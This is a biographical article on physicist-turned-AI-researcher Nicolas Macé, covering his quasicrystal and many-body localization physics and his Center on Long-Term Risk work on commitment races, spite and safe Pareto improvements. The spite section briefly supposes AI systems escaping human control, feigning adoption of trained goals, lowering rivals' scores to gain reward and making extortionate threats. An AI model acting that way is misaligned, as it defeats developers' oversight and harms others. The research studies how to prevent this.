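# Nicolas Macé: from theoretical physics to the Center on Long-Term Risk

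## Career, roles and collaborators

Nicolas Macé is a theoretical physicist who moved into research on cooperation and conflict among AI systems. He worked on the quantum physics of materials in two French laboratories, first in Orsay and then in Toulouse. In 2021 he took a summer research fellowship at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research charity that works on reducing worst-case risks from advanced AI, and he later joined its staff. His work there, chiefly with Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, uses game theory and decision theory to study when capable agents would cooperate or fight, and how an agent should choose when it understands little about the consequences of its choices.

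Most of the evidence that dates Macé's career is incidental and comes from the addresses printed on papers and the lists of staff and fellows on CLR's website.

### Orsay and Toulouse

In 2016 Macé published a paper in *Physical Review B* with Anuradha Jagannathan and Frédéric Piéchon. The theory group at the Laboratoire de Physique des Solides in Orsay lists it among its work on quasicrystals, solids whose atoms have long-range order but no periodically repeating pattern. *Critical eigenstates and their properties in one and two dimensional quasicrystals* (June 2017) lists Macé, Jagannathan, Piéchon and Pavel Kalugin at the same laboratory. The fifth author, Rémy Mosseri, worked at Université Pierre et Marie Curie.

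By the end of 2018 Macé was in Toulouse. *Many-body localization in a quasiperiodic Fibonacci chain* (Macé, Laflorencie and Alet, 2019), which the journal received on 21 December 2018, lists all three at the Laboratoire de Physique Théorique there and gives a laboratory e-mail address for Macé. So he changed laboratories between June 2017 and December 2018.

Macé very likely did his doctorate at Orsay and his postdoc at Toulouse, but this is an inference. CLR's short biography mentions a PhD and a postdoc in theoretical physics without naming either institution, and his Orsay address predates his Toulouse one. The title and date of his thesis and the names of his supervisors are unconfirmed. Jagannathan and Piéchon co-wrote both of the Orsay papers, but co-authorship alone doesn't establish whether they were his supervisors or colleagues.

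The end of Macé's time in Toulouse is harder to date than its beginning. Laflorencie, Lemarié and Macé (2022), in *Topological order in random interacting Ising-Majorana chains stabilized by many-body localization*, still gave his Toulouse address in January 2022, and so did Mu, Macé and colleagues (2022), in *Superfluidity vs prethermalisation in a nonlinear Floquet system*, that July. By then his CLR fellowship was well over. These addresses don't prove that he still worked in Toulouse in 2022, because physicists normally print the address where they did the research, and papers often come out long afterwards. In the January paper's acknowledgements, the three physicists thank a computing centre for grants of machine time numbered 2020 and 2021, which suggests that the work was done earlier.

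### The move to CLR

CLR ran its 2021 Summer Research Fellowship from the end of June to the end of October, with two cohorts of seven fellows. *CLR's Annual Report 2021* lists Macé in the second group, with Francis Rhys Ward, Jack Koch, Julia Karbing, Lewis Hammond, Megan Kinniment-Williams and Sara Haxhia. If the groups are in chronological order, and if each cohort stayed for nine weeks, the length CLR offered the following year, he would have arrived around the end of August.

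The next year's hiring notice, *Apply to CLR as a researcher or summer research fellow!* (Chi, 2022), describes the fellow's role more clearly. Fellows would spend nine weeks as part of the team, working on their own projects with one CLR researcher as a mentor and regular contact with the staff and other fellows. The notice, dated 1 February 2022, also advertised permanent research posts, whose holders would pursue their own questions.

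Macé took up a post of that second kind sometime between the autumn of 2021 and 2023. He was a fellow in 2021, and the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) had named him as a member of one of its research groups by the time of its 2023 fundraiser. The available evidence doesn't establish whether he started in 2022. CLR was advertising posts that February, and his first game-theory paper dates from that year, but the advertisement shows only that CLR was recruiting, and the paper could have grown out of his fellowship.

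The date of his departure is equally uncertain. An older version of the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Team* page lists him as a researcher. A stored copy is dated November 2025, but the page probably describes the charity as it was in about 2023, because its list of summer fellows stops that year, although CLR took ten more fellows in 2024 and another four in 2025. In November 2026 the current *Team* page listed Macé only among the fellows of 2021. It did not include him among the staff, or among the research affiliates, trustees or advisors, where several other former employees appear. He had left by then, but even the year is unclear, and so is any later post.

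CLR's biography gives no reason for the change of field. A background in physics was not unusual at the charity. Maxime Riché, a colleague in Macé's research group, had a master's degree in physics from Toulouse, and Paul Knott, another researcher, had a doctorate in quantum physics and had completed three postdocs.

### Whether the physicist and the CLR researcher are one person

All of this assumes that the Nicolas Macé of the physics papers is the Nicolas Macé of CLR. A publication list with both kinds of work would support this, but two public indexes each show only one kind. A computer-science index lists a 2022 paper on the evolution of preferences and a 2025 conference paper on bargaining between computer programs under that name, but no physics. Rankless' profile of *Nicolas Macé*, built on the open database OpenAlex, lists eight papers, all in physics, with 424 citations in total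 and co-authors such as Fabien Alet, Nicolas Laflorencie and Gabriel Lemarié.

This doesn't count much against the match, because a computer-science index wouldn't be expected to include physics papers. The OpenAlex profile seems incomplete even within physics. It lists ten co-authors, but neither Jagannathan nor Piéchon is among them, so it appears to omit the Orsay years. Yet the Orsay physicist and the Toulouse physicist are plainly the same man, since the 2016 and 2019 papers analyse the same rather specialised model, the Fibonacci chain.

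The evidence for the identification is that the full name, the field, and the sequence of one doctorate and one postdoc all match. The timing also fits, since Macé's game-theory papers begin in 2022, the year of the last physics papers with the Toulouse address. It would be a considerable coincidence if two theoretical physicists with the same name had finished postdocs at about the same time. The identification is therefore very probable, but the evidence is circumstantial. A CV or an ORCID record (a researcher's own register of publications) covering both fields would confirm it.

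### CLR, s-risks and conflict

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is a charity in England and Wales, number 1195079, with a board of six trustees. Jonas Vollmer and Lucius Caviola were among its founders in 2013. CLR's *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021* gives its mission as addressing the worst-case risks from the development and deployment of advanced AI, in order to reduce the worst risks of astronomical suffering. These are usually called s-risks, meaning risks of events that cause suffering on a cosmically significant scale.

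An s-risk is the risk of a future in which a great many inhabitants suffer terribly. It differs from extinction risk, the more familiar worry about advanced AI, because extinction would leave no one to suffer. Someone whose priority is preventing such suffering may choose different research from someone whose priority is preventing extinction.

CLR chose to focus largely on conflict. In the year of Macé's fellowship, it published twelve research reports and spent much of its effort modelling how future conflicts might arise. Two workshops at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted a CLR paper in the young field of cooperative AI. The charity also advised a grantmaker on building up that field.

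Conflict leads to suffering mainly through threats. If two powerful AI systems act for different people or pursue different goals, and each wants something the other controls, one could try to extract a concession by threatening whatever the other most wants to avoid. If the other cares about the welfare of sentient beings, the most effective threat may be to make such beings suffer. A threat that works does no harm beyond the concession, so the danger is that a threat fails and the threatener carries it out.

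CLR's causes of conflict group worked on the possibility that highly intelligent AI systems could still fight each other, even though fighting destroys things that both sides could have divided between them. If sufficiently intelligent systems would see this and strike a deal, more capable AI would solve the problem on its own, and the group would have little to do.

Clifton led the group. The other members at the time of the 2023 fundraiser were Anni Leskelä, DiGiovanni, Julian Stastny, Riché, Mia Taylor and Macé. Four of the seven had come through the summer fellowship: DiGiovanni and Stastny in 2020, Macé in 2021 and Taylor in 2022. Macé was the only one whose staff biography listed a completed doctorate. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, he studied the mechanisms behind cooperation and conflict and their "macrostrategic implications", meaning what they imply for the largest choices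 about how to steer AI development.

### Chicken and the use of commitment

The two-player game Chicken shows why intelligence might not be enough to prevent conflict. Each player wants the other to yield, and both do worst if neither yields. In the version below, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are illustrative, and only their order matters for the basic structure.

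| | B yields | B insists |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A insists** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

A does best by insisting if it expects B to yield (getting 4 instead of 3), and by yielding if it expects B to insist (getting 1 instead of 0). The same is true for B. So without randomising, there are two stable outcomes, one where A gets its way and one where B does, and the players disagree about which is better. The compromise where both yield is not stable, because either player could gain by insisting instead.

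In a third equilibrium, both players randomise. Let *p* be the probability that the opponent insists. Yielding then earns 3(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 3 − 2*p*, and insisting earns 4(1 − *p*), or 4 − 4*p*. The two are equal when *p* is one half. If each side insists half the time, they collide in a quarter of all encounters and each earns 2 on average, even though both are rational and would prefer the compromise.

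A commitment binds a player in advance to a course of action, often to influence what others do. Suppose that A can bind itself to insist, and that B sees this before choosing. B then gets 1 if it yields and 0 if it doesn't, so B yields and A gets 4. A has done better by removing one of its own options than it could have hoped to do by keeping it. This works only if the commitment is credible and B sees it before choosing.

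But B can reason in the same way. If both bind themselves to insist before either sees what the other has done, they get the worst outcome in the table, and neither can back out. Let *q* be the chance that the other side has already committed. A player who commits gets 4(1 − *q*) on average. A player who waits gets 3(1 − *q*) + *q*, assuming they yield to a committed opponent and reach the compromise with an uncommitted one. Committing is therefore better whenever *q* is below one half. Since *q* presumably rises over time, each side has a reason to commit before the other does, and possibly before it has thought it through.

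Researchers call this situation a commitment race. Daniel Kokotajlo, once CLR's lead researcher, worked on the subject and mentored summer fellows. Commitment races are also the starting point of *Open-minded updatelessness*, a post in which Macé, Clifton and Kollin worried that such races could push early artificial general intelligence into binding policies while it was still unaware of possibilities that mattered to the choice.

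The two players could still avoid a collision by tossing a coin and letting the winner insist. Each would then have an expected payoff of 2.5, and neither would gain by disobeying the result. But they would have to agree to the toss before either committed, and a player who thinks it can commit first has little reason to accept a fair toss. So the objection from intelligence has some force where the parties can talk early and trust what they hear, but much less otherwise.

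### DiGiovanni, Clifton and Kollin

Anthony DiGiovanni came to the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) as a summer fellow in 2020, a year before Macé, with a master's degree in statistics from the University of Michigan. As a researcher in the causes of conflict group, he worked on formal models of how AI agents might fail to cooperate. Some used evolutionary game theory, which studies the strategies that spread through a population, and others used open-source game theory, in which players can read one another's code. He had also written on suffering-focused ethics. In November 2026 CLR listed him as research lead, and he was the only one of Macé's three main co-authors still on its research staff. He heads its work on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to all players' strategies that, whatever the original strategies were, leave nobody worse off and sometimes leave someone better off.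 Part of his job is to turn that theory into recommendations for the leading AI companies.

Jesse Clifton was both CLR's executive director and the head of Macé's group. He was also a doctoral student in statistics, specialising in reinforcement learning, which trains software by reward. His main interest was in methods for getting AI systems to cooperate, which he studied using game theory and machine learning. By November 2026 he had given up the directorship and sat on the board of trustees. Tristan Cook, who had been a summer fellow in the same year as Macé, had succeeded him as head of the charity, with the title of managing director. CLR's description of itself also no longer mentioned the causes of conflict group. The charity now divided its researchers into a conceptual team, which included DiGiovanni, and an empirical team, several of whose members worked on large language models.

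Sylvester Kollin had the briefest recorded connection with CLR. He was a summer fellow in 2022. *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a topic page on the discussion forum LessWrong, dates his post with Macé and Clifton to 10 July 2023. Neither version of CLR's team page lists him among the permanent staff. In his Effective Altruism Forum profile, *Sylvester Kollin*, as of November 2024, he described himself as a PhD student at Stockholm University.

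## Physics research at Orsay and Toulouse

Judging by the subjects of his papers, Macé's field was almost certainly condensed-matter theory, which studies how large numbers of electrons or atoms behave together in solids and similar systems. Fabien Alet, a regular co-author in Toulouse, describes his own research as condensed-matter theory and statistical mechanics. Most of Macé's papers are about when a quantum system spreads out and when it gets stuck.

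### Quasicrystals and the Fibonacci chain

A quasicrystal scatters X-rays into sharp spots, as an ordinary crystal does, although its pattern never repeats periodically. The simplest theoretical example is the Fibonacci chain, which has only one dimension. In *The Fibonacci quasicrystal*, Jagannathan (2021) calls it the "fruitfly" of the subject.

A substitution rule generates the chain by starting with the letter b and repeatedly replacing every a with ab and every b with a. This gives b, a, ab, aba, abaab, abaababa and so on, with lengths 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, the Fibonacci numbers. The ratio of a's to b's approaches the golden ratio, about 1.618. Because that number is irrational, the infinite sequence cannot be periodic.

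Each letter represents a bond between two neighbouring atoms. In the tight-binding model, an electron can hop from an atom to either neighbour, with strength *t*ₐ across an a-bond and *t*_b across a b-bond. The model ignores the forces between electrons, so apart from the overall energy scale, the electron's behaviour depends only on the ratio ρ = *t*ₐ/*t*_b. If ρ = 1, the bonds are identical and the chain is an ordinary crystal.

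A quantum state gives each atom an amplitude ψ, whose square is proportional to the probability of finding the electron there. In a periodic crystal the states are extended, which means that the electron is spread evenly along the whole length. In a random chain the states are generally localized, so the amplitude decays exponentially away from some centre and the material insulates. Physicists had long believed, mostly from numerical work, that quasicrystals have critical states, which are intermediate between extended and localized.

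In *Fractal dimensions of the wavefunctions and local spectral measures* (2016), Macé, Jagannathan and Piéchon used an approximation to calculate how all the states of the Fibonacci chain scale with its length. Their results agreed well with numerical solutions. Their 2017 paper with Kalugin and Mosseri covers only one state of this chain but solves it exactly for any value of ρ.

### An exact critical state

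The state in question has zero energy, in the middle of the chain's energy range. At this energy, the contributions that reach any atom from its two neighbours must cancel:

*t*ᵢψ(*i*) + *t*ᵢ₊₁ψ(*i*+2) = 0.

The amplitude two sites along therefore depends only on the two bonds in between. Crossing ab multiplies the amplitude by −ρ, crossing ba multiplies it by −1/ρ, and crossing aa only flips its sign. (The pair bb never occurs.) Even and odd sites don't affect each other, so one can set the amplitude to zero on all the odd sites. Macé and colleagues kept count of the factors of ρ with a "height" *h*, which goes up by 1 for each ab, down by 1 for each ba, and stays the same for aa. After *m* pairs of bonds,

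ψ(2*m*) = (−1)^*m* ρ^*h*(*m*) ψ(0).

Take the chain abaababa with ρ = 1/2 and ψ(0) = 1. Its bonds pair up as ab, aa, ba, ba.

| Site | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pair just crossed** | none | ab | aa | ba | ba |
| **Height *h*** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Amplitude ψ** | 1 | −1/2 | 1/2 | −1 | 2 |

The amplitudes thus have sizes 1, 1/2, 1/2, 1 and 2. The nature of the state depends on how much the height varies along a much longer chain.

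In a chain with randomly ordered bonds, the height is a random walk. Each pair adds +1, −1 or 0 independently of the others, so the typical height after a length *L* grows as √*L*. The height in the Fibonacci chain is much more constrained. Applying the substitution rule three times to the pair ab gives abaababa, the chain in the table. The height rises by 1 over the original pair and falls by 1 over its replacement. Similarly, it rises by 1 over the replacement for ba and does not change over the replacement for aa. Three substitutions therefore stretch the chain by a factor of about 4.24 but only reverse the sign of the height differences between the old sites. The new sites in between add detail of at most one step.

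Each such stretching therefore acts like a step of a random walk. After *t* stretchings, the typical height is proportional to √*t*, while the length *L* grows as 4.24^*t*. Since *t* is proportional to log *L*, the typical height grows only as √(log *L*).

For a chain of a million bonds, the formulas give a typical height of about 2 in the Fibonacci case and about 500 in a random chain with equal numbers of a and b. With ρ = 1/2, amplitudes typically vary by a factor of about 4 in the Fibonacci chain and by a factor of 2⁵⁰⁰, or roughly 10¹⁵⁰, in the random chain. The random chain confines the electron to a small region, but the Fibonacci chain cannot, because comparable peaks recur at ever greater distances.

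But the state isn't extended either, because the height has no upper limit. Its extreme values grow as log *L*, and ρ raised to a multiple of log *L* is a power of *L*. Peaks and troughs therefore scale as powers of the chain's length, with different powers at different sites. Physicists call such a state multifractal, and here multifractality shows that the state is critical.

A fractal dimension, *d*, measures how widely the electron spreads. The number of sites that effectively share the electron grows as *L*^*d*, where *L* is the length of the chain and *d* is 1 for an extended state and 0 for a localized one. For ρ = 1/2, the formula that Macé and colleagues derived gives *d* ≈ 0.57 by the most common way of counting those sites, so if the chain becomes a million times longer, the electron spreads over only about 2,500 times as many sites.

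The physicists tested whether the absence of randomness is enough to keep the Fibonacci state from localizing by examining another deterministic chain, built with the rule a→abbb, b→a. This chain never repeats, but it lacks the long-range order of a quasicrystal. Its maximum height grows roughly as *L*^0.44, close to the square-root growth in a random chain, and they concluded that its zero-energy state is localized. The absence of randomness is therefore not enough, and the slow growth of heights in the Fibonacci chain comes from its quasiperiodic order.

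The height also determines how well the chain conducts at zero energy. With a wire attached to each end, the fraction of the electron wave that gets through depends only on the difference in height between the ends. In the worked example, the whole wave gets through from site 0 to site 6, which have the same height, and 64 per cent gets through from site 0 to site 8. Perfect transmission is possible over any distance, although the average transmission over many lengths falls towards zero as a power of *L*.

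Two-dimensional quasicrystals are much harder to solve, and theorists had hardly any solutions for them. Pavel Kalugin and a colleague, Katz, had earlier proposed a form for the lowest-energy state on two well-known tilings, the Penrose and the Ammann–Beenker, in which the amplitude is the exponential of a height multiplied by a factor that depends on the local arrangement of tiles. The 2017 paper extends this form to models in which a site's energy depends on its number of neighbours. Calculations on patches of up to 138,601 sites matched the predicted multifractal pattern. The solution is less complete than in one dimension, because the physicists had to extract one constant in the exponent from the numerical results.

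Other methods had already yielded the fractal dimensions of the zero-energy state in one dimension. Macé and his co-authors advanced on this by deriving them from the geometry of the chain, using an approach that carries over to two dimensions. Jagannathan gives the derivation a subsection of her review, though she co-authored the original and so is not a neutral judge. *Experimental Observation of Multifractality in Fibonacci Chains* (2022) later cited both Orsay papers.

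### Localization by interactions

The Orsay models leave out the forces between particles, but the models Macé studied in Toulouse include them. Interacting particles normally exchange energy until the system reaches thermal equilibrium and no local trace of its starting state remains. In many-body localization, a disordered or quasiperiodic potential prevents an interacting quantum system from reaching this equilibrium.

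With Nicolas Laflorencie and Alet, Macé studied a Fibonacci chain of up to 24 sites. This time the hopping strength was the same everywhere, and the energies of the sites, +*h* or −*h*, followed the Fibonacci sequence. Particles on neighbouring sites repelled each other with a fixed strength, Δ = 1 in the model's units. Macé and colleagues found that this chain localizes, with a transition somewhere between *h* = 2 and *h* = 3.5. Without the repulsion, all its states are critical and it never localizes, however large *h* is. The result was unexpected because interactions usually help particles to move.

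Part of the evidence comes from the spacing of the energy levels. In a thermal system, neighbouring levels repel each other, and the ratio of the smaller to the larger of two adjacent gaps averages about 0.53. In a localized system, the levels are independent and the average is about 0.39. The computed average approached 0.53 for *h* below about 1.5 and 0.39 for *h* above about 3.5. The physicists also simulated the chain starting from a known arrangement of particles. At low *h* the arrangement faded away, while from about *h* = 2.5 some of it persisted throughout the simulation.

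The range for the transition is wide partly because the model has few distinct samples. A random potential can be redrawn thousands of times, but the Fibonacci sequence contains only *L* + 1 different stretches of length *L*. After excluding the one symmetric stretch and counting mirror images once, the team had 12 distinct chains at the largest size.

Deep in the localized phase, many sites had an average occupation of about 0.15 or 0.85, although most should be nearly full or nearly empty. A four-site model reproduces these values. In it, two adjacent sites with energy parameter +*h* sit between two sites with −*h* and share one particle unevenly.

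The team tentatively suggested that the average repulsion each particle experiences from its neighbours causes localization by smoothing the abrupt jumps in the Fibonacci potential. In this explanation, the jumps produce the free chain's critical states, whereas a smoother quasiperiodic potential has a localized phase.

Soon afterwards, Varma and Žnidarič (2019), in *Diffusive transport in a quasiperiodic Fibonacci chain*, found that weak interactions make the chain diffusive at any potential strength, which rules out localization there. This doesn't contradict the Toulouse team's numerical result at Δ = 1, and the team had left the weakly interacting case open. But it is a problem for their explanation, which should apply to even the slightest interaction. Varma and Žnidarič found that averaging over the neighbours in this way wrongly predicts slower-than-diffusive transport when interactions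 are weak.

### Multifractality across the transition

In *Multifractal Scalings across the Many-Body Localization Transition*, Macé, Alet and Laflorencie (2018) applied the idea of a fractal dimension to the standard model of many-body localization, a chain of quantum spins, each pointing up or down, with interactions between neighbours and a random magnetic field between −*h* and *h* at each site. The largest chains had 24 spins, which have 2,704,156 possible configurations with equal numbers up and down.

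The physicists treated each configuration as a point in a network and measured how much of the network a state occupies. If there are *N* configurations, a state effectively occupies a number of them proportional to *N*^*D*. In the thermal phase they found *D* = 1, so a state occupies a fixed share of the network however large the network is. *D* jumped at the transition, near a disorder strength of *h* = 3.8, and was below 1 throughout the localized phase. At strong disorder *D* fell in proportion to 1/*h*, reaching zero only in the limit of infinite disorder.

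As the chain grows, a many-body localized state occupies more and more configurations, even though its share of the total shrinks toward zero. It therefore isn't localized in this network. An ordinary localized electron, by contrast, stays on a limited number of sites however long the chain is. The finding that *D* = 1 throughout the thermal phase was also evidence against an intermediate phase, neither thermal nor localized, that some physicists had proposed.

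Calculations of this size need a way to find states in the middle of the energy range without solving for all of them. Macé had worked on such a method with Francesca Pietracaprina, David Luitz and Alet, in a paper Alet lists under 2018. In a 2022 paper in *Physical Review X*, Macé, Olivier Giraud, Eric Vernier and Alet used the gap ratio to detect symmetries in many-body systems. The January 2022 paper with Laflorencie and Gabriel Lemarié is about topological order stabilized by many-body localization.

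It is still unknown whether the localized phase survives in an infinitely long chain. *Long-range resonances in quasiperiodic many-body localization* (2025), by a team including Padhan, Colbois, Alet and Laflorencie, reports no consensus and finds rare states with long-range correlations where the standard tests indicate localization. *Charge Transport Capacity as a Probe of Resonances* (Jiang, Surace and Motrunich, 2026) also calls the matter unclear, because the disorder apparently needed for localization keeps rising as the simulated chains get longer. It is therefore safest to read Macé's values for the transition as describing chains of about two dozen sites.

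### A superfluid that does not heat up

The last of these papers, published in July 2022 after Macé's CLR fellowship, concerns another way to avoid thermal equilibrium. A regularly kicked system of interacting particles normally absorbs energy until it reaches a featureless state of effectively infinite temperature. Faster kicks can delay this for a very long time but don't prevent it.

Mu and colleagues asked whether superfluidity could do better. A superfluid flows past an obstacle without friction if it moves below a critical velocity. They simulated a gas of bosons, particles that can share a single quantum state, moving around a ring of 1,024 sites. Once per period, they briefly switched on both the obstacle and the repulsion between the particles. They raised the obstacle's strength gradually over about a thousand periods to avoid jolting the flow.

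Below the critical velocity, the gas kept flowing and did not heat within 10⁸ driving periods, the longest time they simulated. Above it, the gas stayed cool for a long time and then heated abruptly. The time before heating jumped by nearly two orders of magnitude at the threshold. The threshold closely matched the known formula for a superfluid without kicks. Replacing the single obstacle with a random potential gave the same two regimes, but the threshold was lower and varied between random arrangements.

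The physicists concluded that the slow flow never heats up. The sharp jump at the predicted velocity supports this conclusion, but results over 10⁸ periods can't rule out heating later. Their equation also describes the whole gas by a single average wave, so it leaves out quantum correlations between the particles that might eventually cause heating.

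## Work with DiGiovanni and Clifton on preferences and bargaining

At CLR, Macé wrote two papers and two long posts with only DiGiovanni and Clifton as co-authors. DiGiovanni was first author of both papers, and Macé led both posts. The earliest of these works is about why agents might come to want others to do well or badly. The latest are about how agents with different goals can avoid the worst results of a failed negotiation.

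### How altruism and spite could evolve

Other-regarding preferences give weight, positive or negative, to how well others do. They are an evolutionary puzzle, because an animal that helps or harms a stranger to its own detriment should leave fewer offspring than one that doesn't. In July 2022, DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton re-examined one solution, the indirect evolutionary approach, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*. Agents in ordinary evolutionary game theory inherit actions, but in the indirect approach they inherit preferences and do whatever best satisfies them, given what they know about the other agent's preferences. Selection still depends only on material payoffs.

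The main example in the paper is a game in which each player *i* chooses a number *a*ᵢ and receives

*a*ᵢ(*m* + κ*a*ⱼ − *a*ᵢ),

where *j* is the other player. If κ is negative, each player's action hurts the other, and if κ is positive, it helps. Players don't maximise this payoff itself but their own payoff plus α times the other's. A positive α is altruism, a negative α is spite, and α = 0 is selfishness.

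With κ = −1 and *m* = 10, this describes two firms that sell the same product at a price of 10 minus their total output. The table gives the profit of the firm in each row when the spiteful type has α = −1/3.

| | Other firm selfish | Other firm spiteful |
|---|---|---|
| **Selfish** | 11.1 | 9.0 |
| **Spiteful** | 12.0 | 9.4 |

Two selfish firms produce 3.33 units each. A spiteful firm produces more because it also values the damage to its rival. A selfish rival that knows this cuts its output to 3, and the spiteful firm produces 4 and earns more than a selfish one would have. A firm therefore earns more by being spiteful whether its rival is selfish or spiteful, although two spiteful firms each earn less than two selfish ones. Spite works as a commitment because the rival knows the spiteful firm will not back down.

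Alex Possajennikov had shown in 2000 that the only evolutionarily stable preference in this game, meaning one that resists any rare mutant, is α = κ/(2 − κ). Evolution therefore produces altruistic agents when actions help others and spiteful agents when actions harm them.

But this result requires every agent to adjust to the other's preferences. The selfish firm loses to the spiteful one only because it produces less in response. DiGiovanni and colleagues added agents that always take one fixed action, whoever they face, and proved that other-regarding preferences are then no longer the only stable outcome. In the example, a firm that always produces 3.75 does as well among spiteful firms as they do, so selection does not remove it. A population that always produces the selfish 3.33 is stable in the same weak sense.

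They then subtracted a small penalty from the fitness of agents that optimise, because working out the best response to each opponent takes more computation than repeating one action. However small this penalty, the only stable strategy in a single game is to play the selfish equilibrium action every time. The firm that always produces 3.75 now does better than the spiteful firms it imitates, because it earns the same profit without the penalty. But it isn't stable either, since the best reply to 3.75 is to produce less. The selfish equilibrium output, 3.33, is the only one that is the best reply to itself.

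Real agents play many games, however, and an agent with fixed actions may need a different action for each, while an optimiser can use the same value of α in all of them. DiGiovanni and colleagues penalised agents for each separate action or preference parameter and simulated populations of ten agents that faced two versions of the game. When the penalty was high enough, the populations generally came to consist of optimisers with other-regarding preferences. Those preferences depended on the mix of games. An equal mix of κ = 0.5 and κ = −0.5 produced mild altruism. When one game had strongly harmful effects (κ = −0.75) and the other weakly helpful ones (κ = 0.05), spiteful preferences took over even if the harmful game made up only about a tenth of the total.

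The simulations show only that complexity costs could explain altruism and spite. The researchers tuned the cost per parameter to roughly the smallest value that gave this result, which was 100 to 200 times the cost of optimising. They conceded that this might look unrealistically large, but argued that learning to optimise is a one-off cost, while an agent incurs the cost of a new rule of thumb, and of recognising when to use it, in every new situation. The cost per parameter was also only about one per cent of a typical payoff in the simulated games. A more serious limitation is that agents must be able to see each other's preferences, which gives them a reason to fake their own.

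DiGiovanni and colleagues also used complexity costs to answer an older argument that wasteful preferences such as spite can't be stable. According to this "secret handshake" argument, mutants could spread by behaving like everyone else towards the existing population while cooperating among themselves. But such a mutant needs a more complicated strategy than the agents it would displace. They proved that the extra complexity cost stops it from spreading in a single game, and conjectured the same for many games.

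The paper ends by suggesting that AI systems trained together might become altruistic or spiteful, depending on the games they play. This could happen because training by reward changes a system's behaviour somewhat as selection changes a population, and often favours simple strategies.

### Making AI systems less spiteful

Macé took the lead in developing this suggestion. In September 2023, the Center on Long-Term Risk published *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, a post by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton. The post calls an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is "intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences". This covers a general wish to harm others, vengefulness, and hatred of a particular group, but not punishing others only to deter them.

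Spite makes conflict more attractive. Suppose an agent can split 100 units evenly with a rival or fight a war that would leave it with 40 and the rival with 20. A selfish agent prefers the split, which gives it 50. A spiteful agent that subtracts half of the rival's payoff from its own values the split at 25 and the war at 30, so it prefers the war. A spiteful agent might also cause suffering without any dispute, because it values the harm.

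The post is about what developers could do even if they fail at alignment, or getting an AI system to try to do what they want. Macé and his co-authors reasoned that agents usually try to preserve their preferences, so an early influence on those preferences might last. An AI system without spite that escaped human control would still be dangerous, but it would have less reason to fight destructive wars.

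They described four ways in which training might produce spite. Spite could serve as a commitment, as in the 2022 model. It could be a shortcut to reward, because if developers keep whichever system scores highest, a system can do as well by lowering the others' scores as by raising its own. A system could also learn spite by imitating people who retaliate even when they gain nothing from it. Finally, spite could arise when a useful habit generalises badly. For example, a system may learn to threaten endless punishment. If the threat always works in training, the system never has to carry it out, so training never corrects its severity.

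Most of the proposed remedies follow from these causes. Developers could score systems on absolute rather than relative performance, reward them for benefiting others, and remove vengeful examples from the human data. They could replace zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, with tasks that teach the same skills. They could also remove games like Chicken, where a player gains by being known to refuse to back down. They could search for situations that provoke a system into conflict and penalise any spite.

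These measures may take little effort, but it isn't clear how to tell whether they have worked. Developers will want AI systems to punish some bad behaviour, because a system that never retaliates is easy to exploit. Justified deterrence and spite can look the same, and Macé and colleagues acknowledged that they had no good test to tell them apart.

They also considered whether the remedies could backfire. If rivals know that an AI system isn't spiteful, they may offer it worse deals. Macé and his co-authors expected this effect to be small, partly because rivals may know little about what shaped the system's preferences. But if rivals can't detect spite, it can't work as a commitment, which weakens one of the four reasons to expect it. The other three don't depend on what rivals know, so most of the case for expecting spite remains. The researchers cautiously concluded that reducing spite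 was "moderately more likely to be net-positive than net-negative".

The largest uncertainty is whether anyone can shape the goals of a system that ends up misaligned. If early training has a lasting influence, developers would have to predict which motives a given training process produces and how those motives develop into a final goal. If early training doesn't matter much, the choice of what to reward could still matter, but only if the system adopts the goal it is trained on instead of pretending to. Macé and his co-authors weren't confident that either condition would hold, and argued only that existing knowledge didn't rule it out.

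In the LessWrong comments on *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, one reader asked how spite could be both a commitment device, which is a means to an end, and an intrinsic motive, then found the answer in a footnote on the indirect evolutionary approach. Selection favours spite because it is useful, but the agent needn't see it as useful and simply wants to do harm. Another reader called the topic one of the most tractable ways to reduce s-risks, but pointed out that the analogy with human evolution requires competition between agents during training, which large language models had not so far undergone. This objection weakens the two mechanisms that depend on competition, but not imitation or bad generalisation.

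A third reader questioned the focus on spite alone. In a psychological study of 1,261 people, spitefulness correlated strongly with psychopathy (0.74) and with sadism and Machiavellianism (0.59 each). If such traits also cluster in AI systems, developers might do better to target the whole cluster. That is far from certain, because the human correlations may have evolutionary causes that training doesn't reproduce. The idea found some acceptance at the research organisation Forethought, whose list of *Project Ideas* included the absence of spiteful preferences among the dispositions that might help AI systems deal well with other powerful actors.

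### Program games and safe Pareto improvements

Agents without spite can still end up in a costly conflict if each expects the other to give in. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) asked how far AI systems could limit the damage if they could read each other's code. The first version appeared in March 2024, and the final one in May 2025 at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents.

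In a program game, each player submits a computer program that can read the other players' programs before acting. This allows conditional promises, such as "cooperate if your code is the same as mine, otherwise don't". But transparency doesn't ensure agreement. The paper gives the example of two AI assistants that must agree on a meeting time. Each expects the other to be running a program that gives in to a stubborn opponent, so it is rational for each to submit a program that insists on its own favourite slot, and no meeting takes place.

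A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) can limit such losses without risking leaving anyone worse off. For example, two countries about to fight over a territory could instead hold a lottery in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. Neither side gives up bargaining power, and both avoid the damage of a war. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, the idea goes back to unpublished work that Caspar Oesterheld did at the charity in 2016.

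Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer later formalised SPIs for people who delegate a game to representatives and have no probabilities for how those representatives will play. DiGiovanni and colleagues asked whether players who do have such probabilities, and who maximise their expected payoff, would each choose an SPI for selfish reasons.

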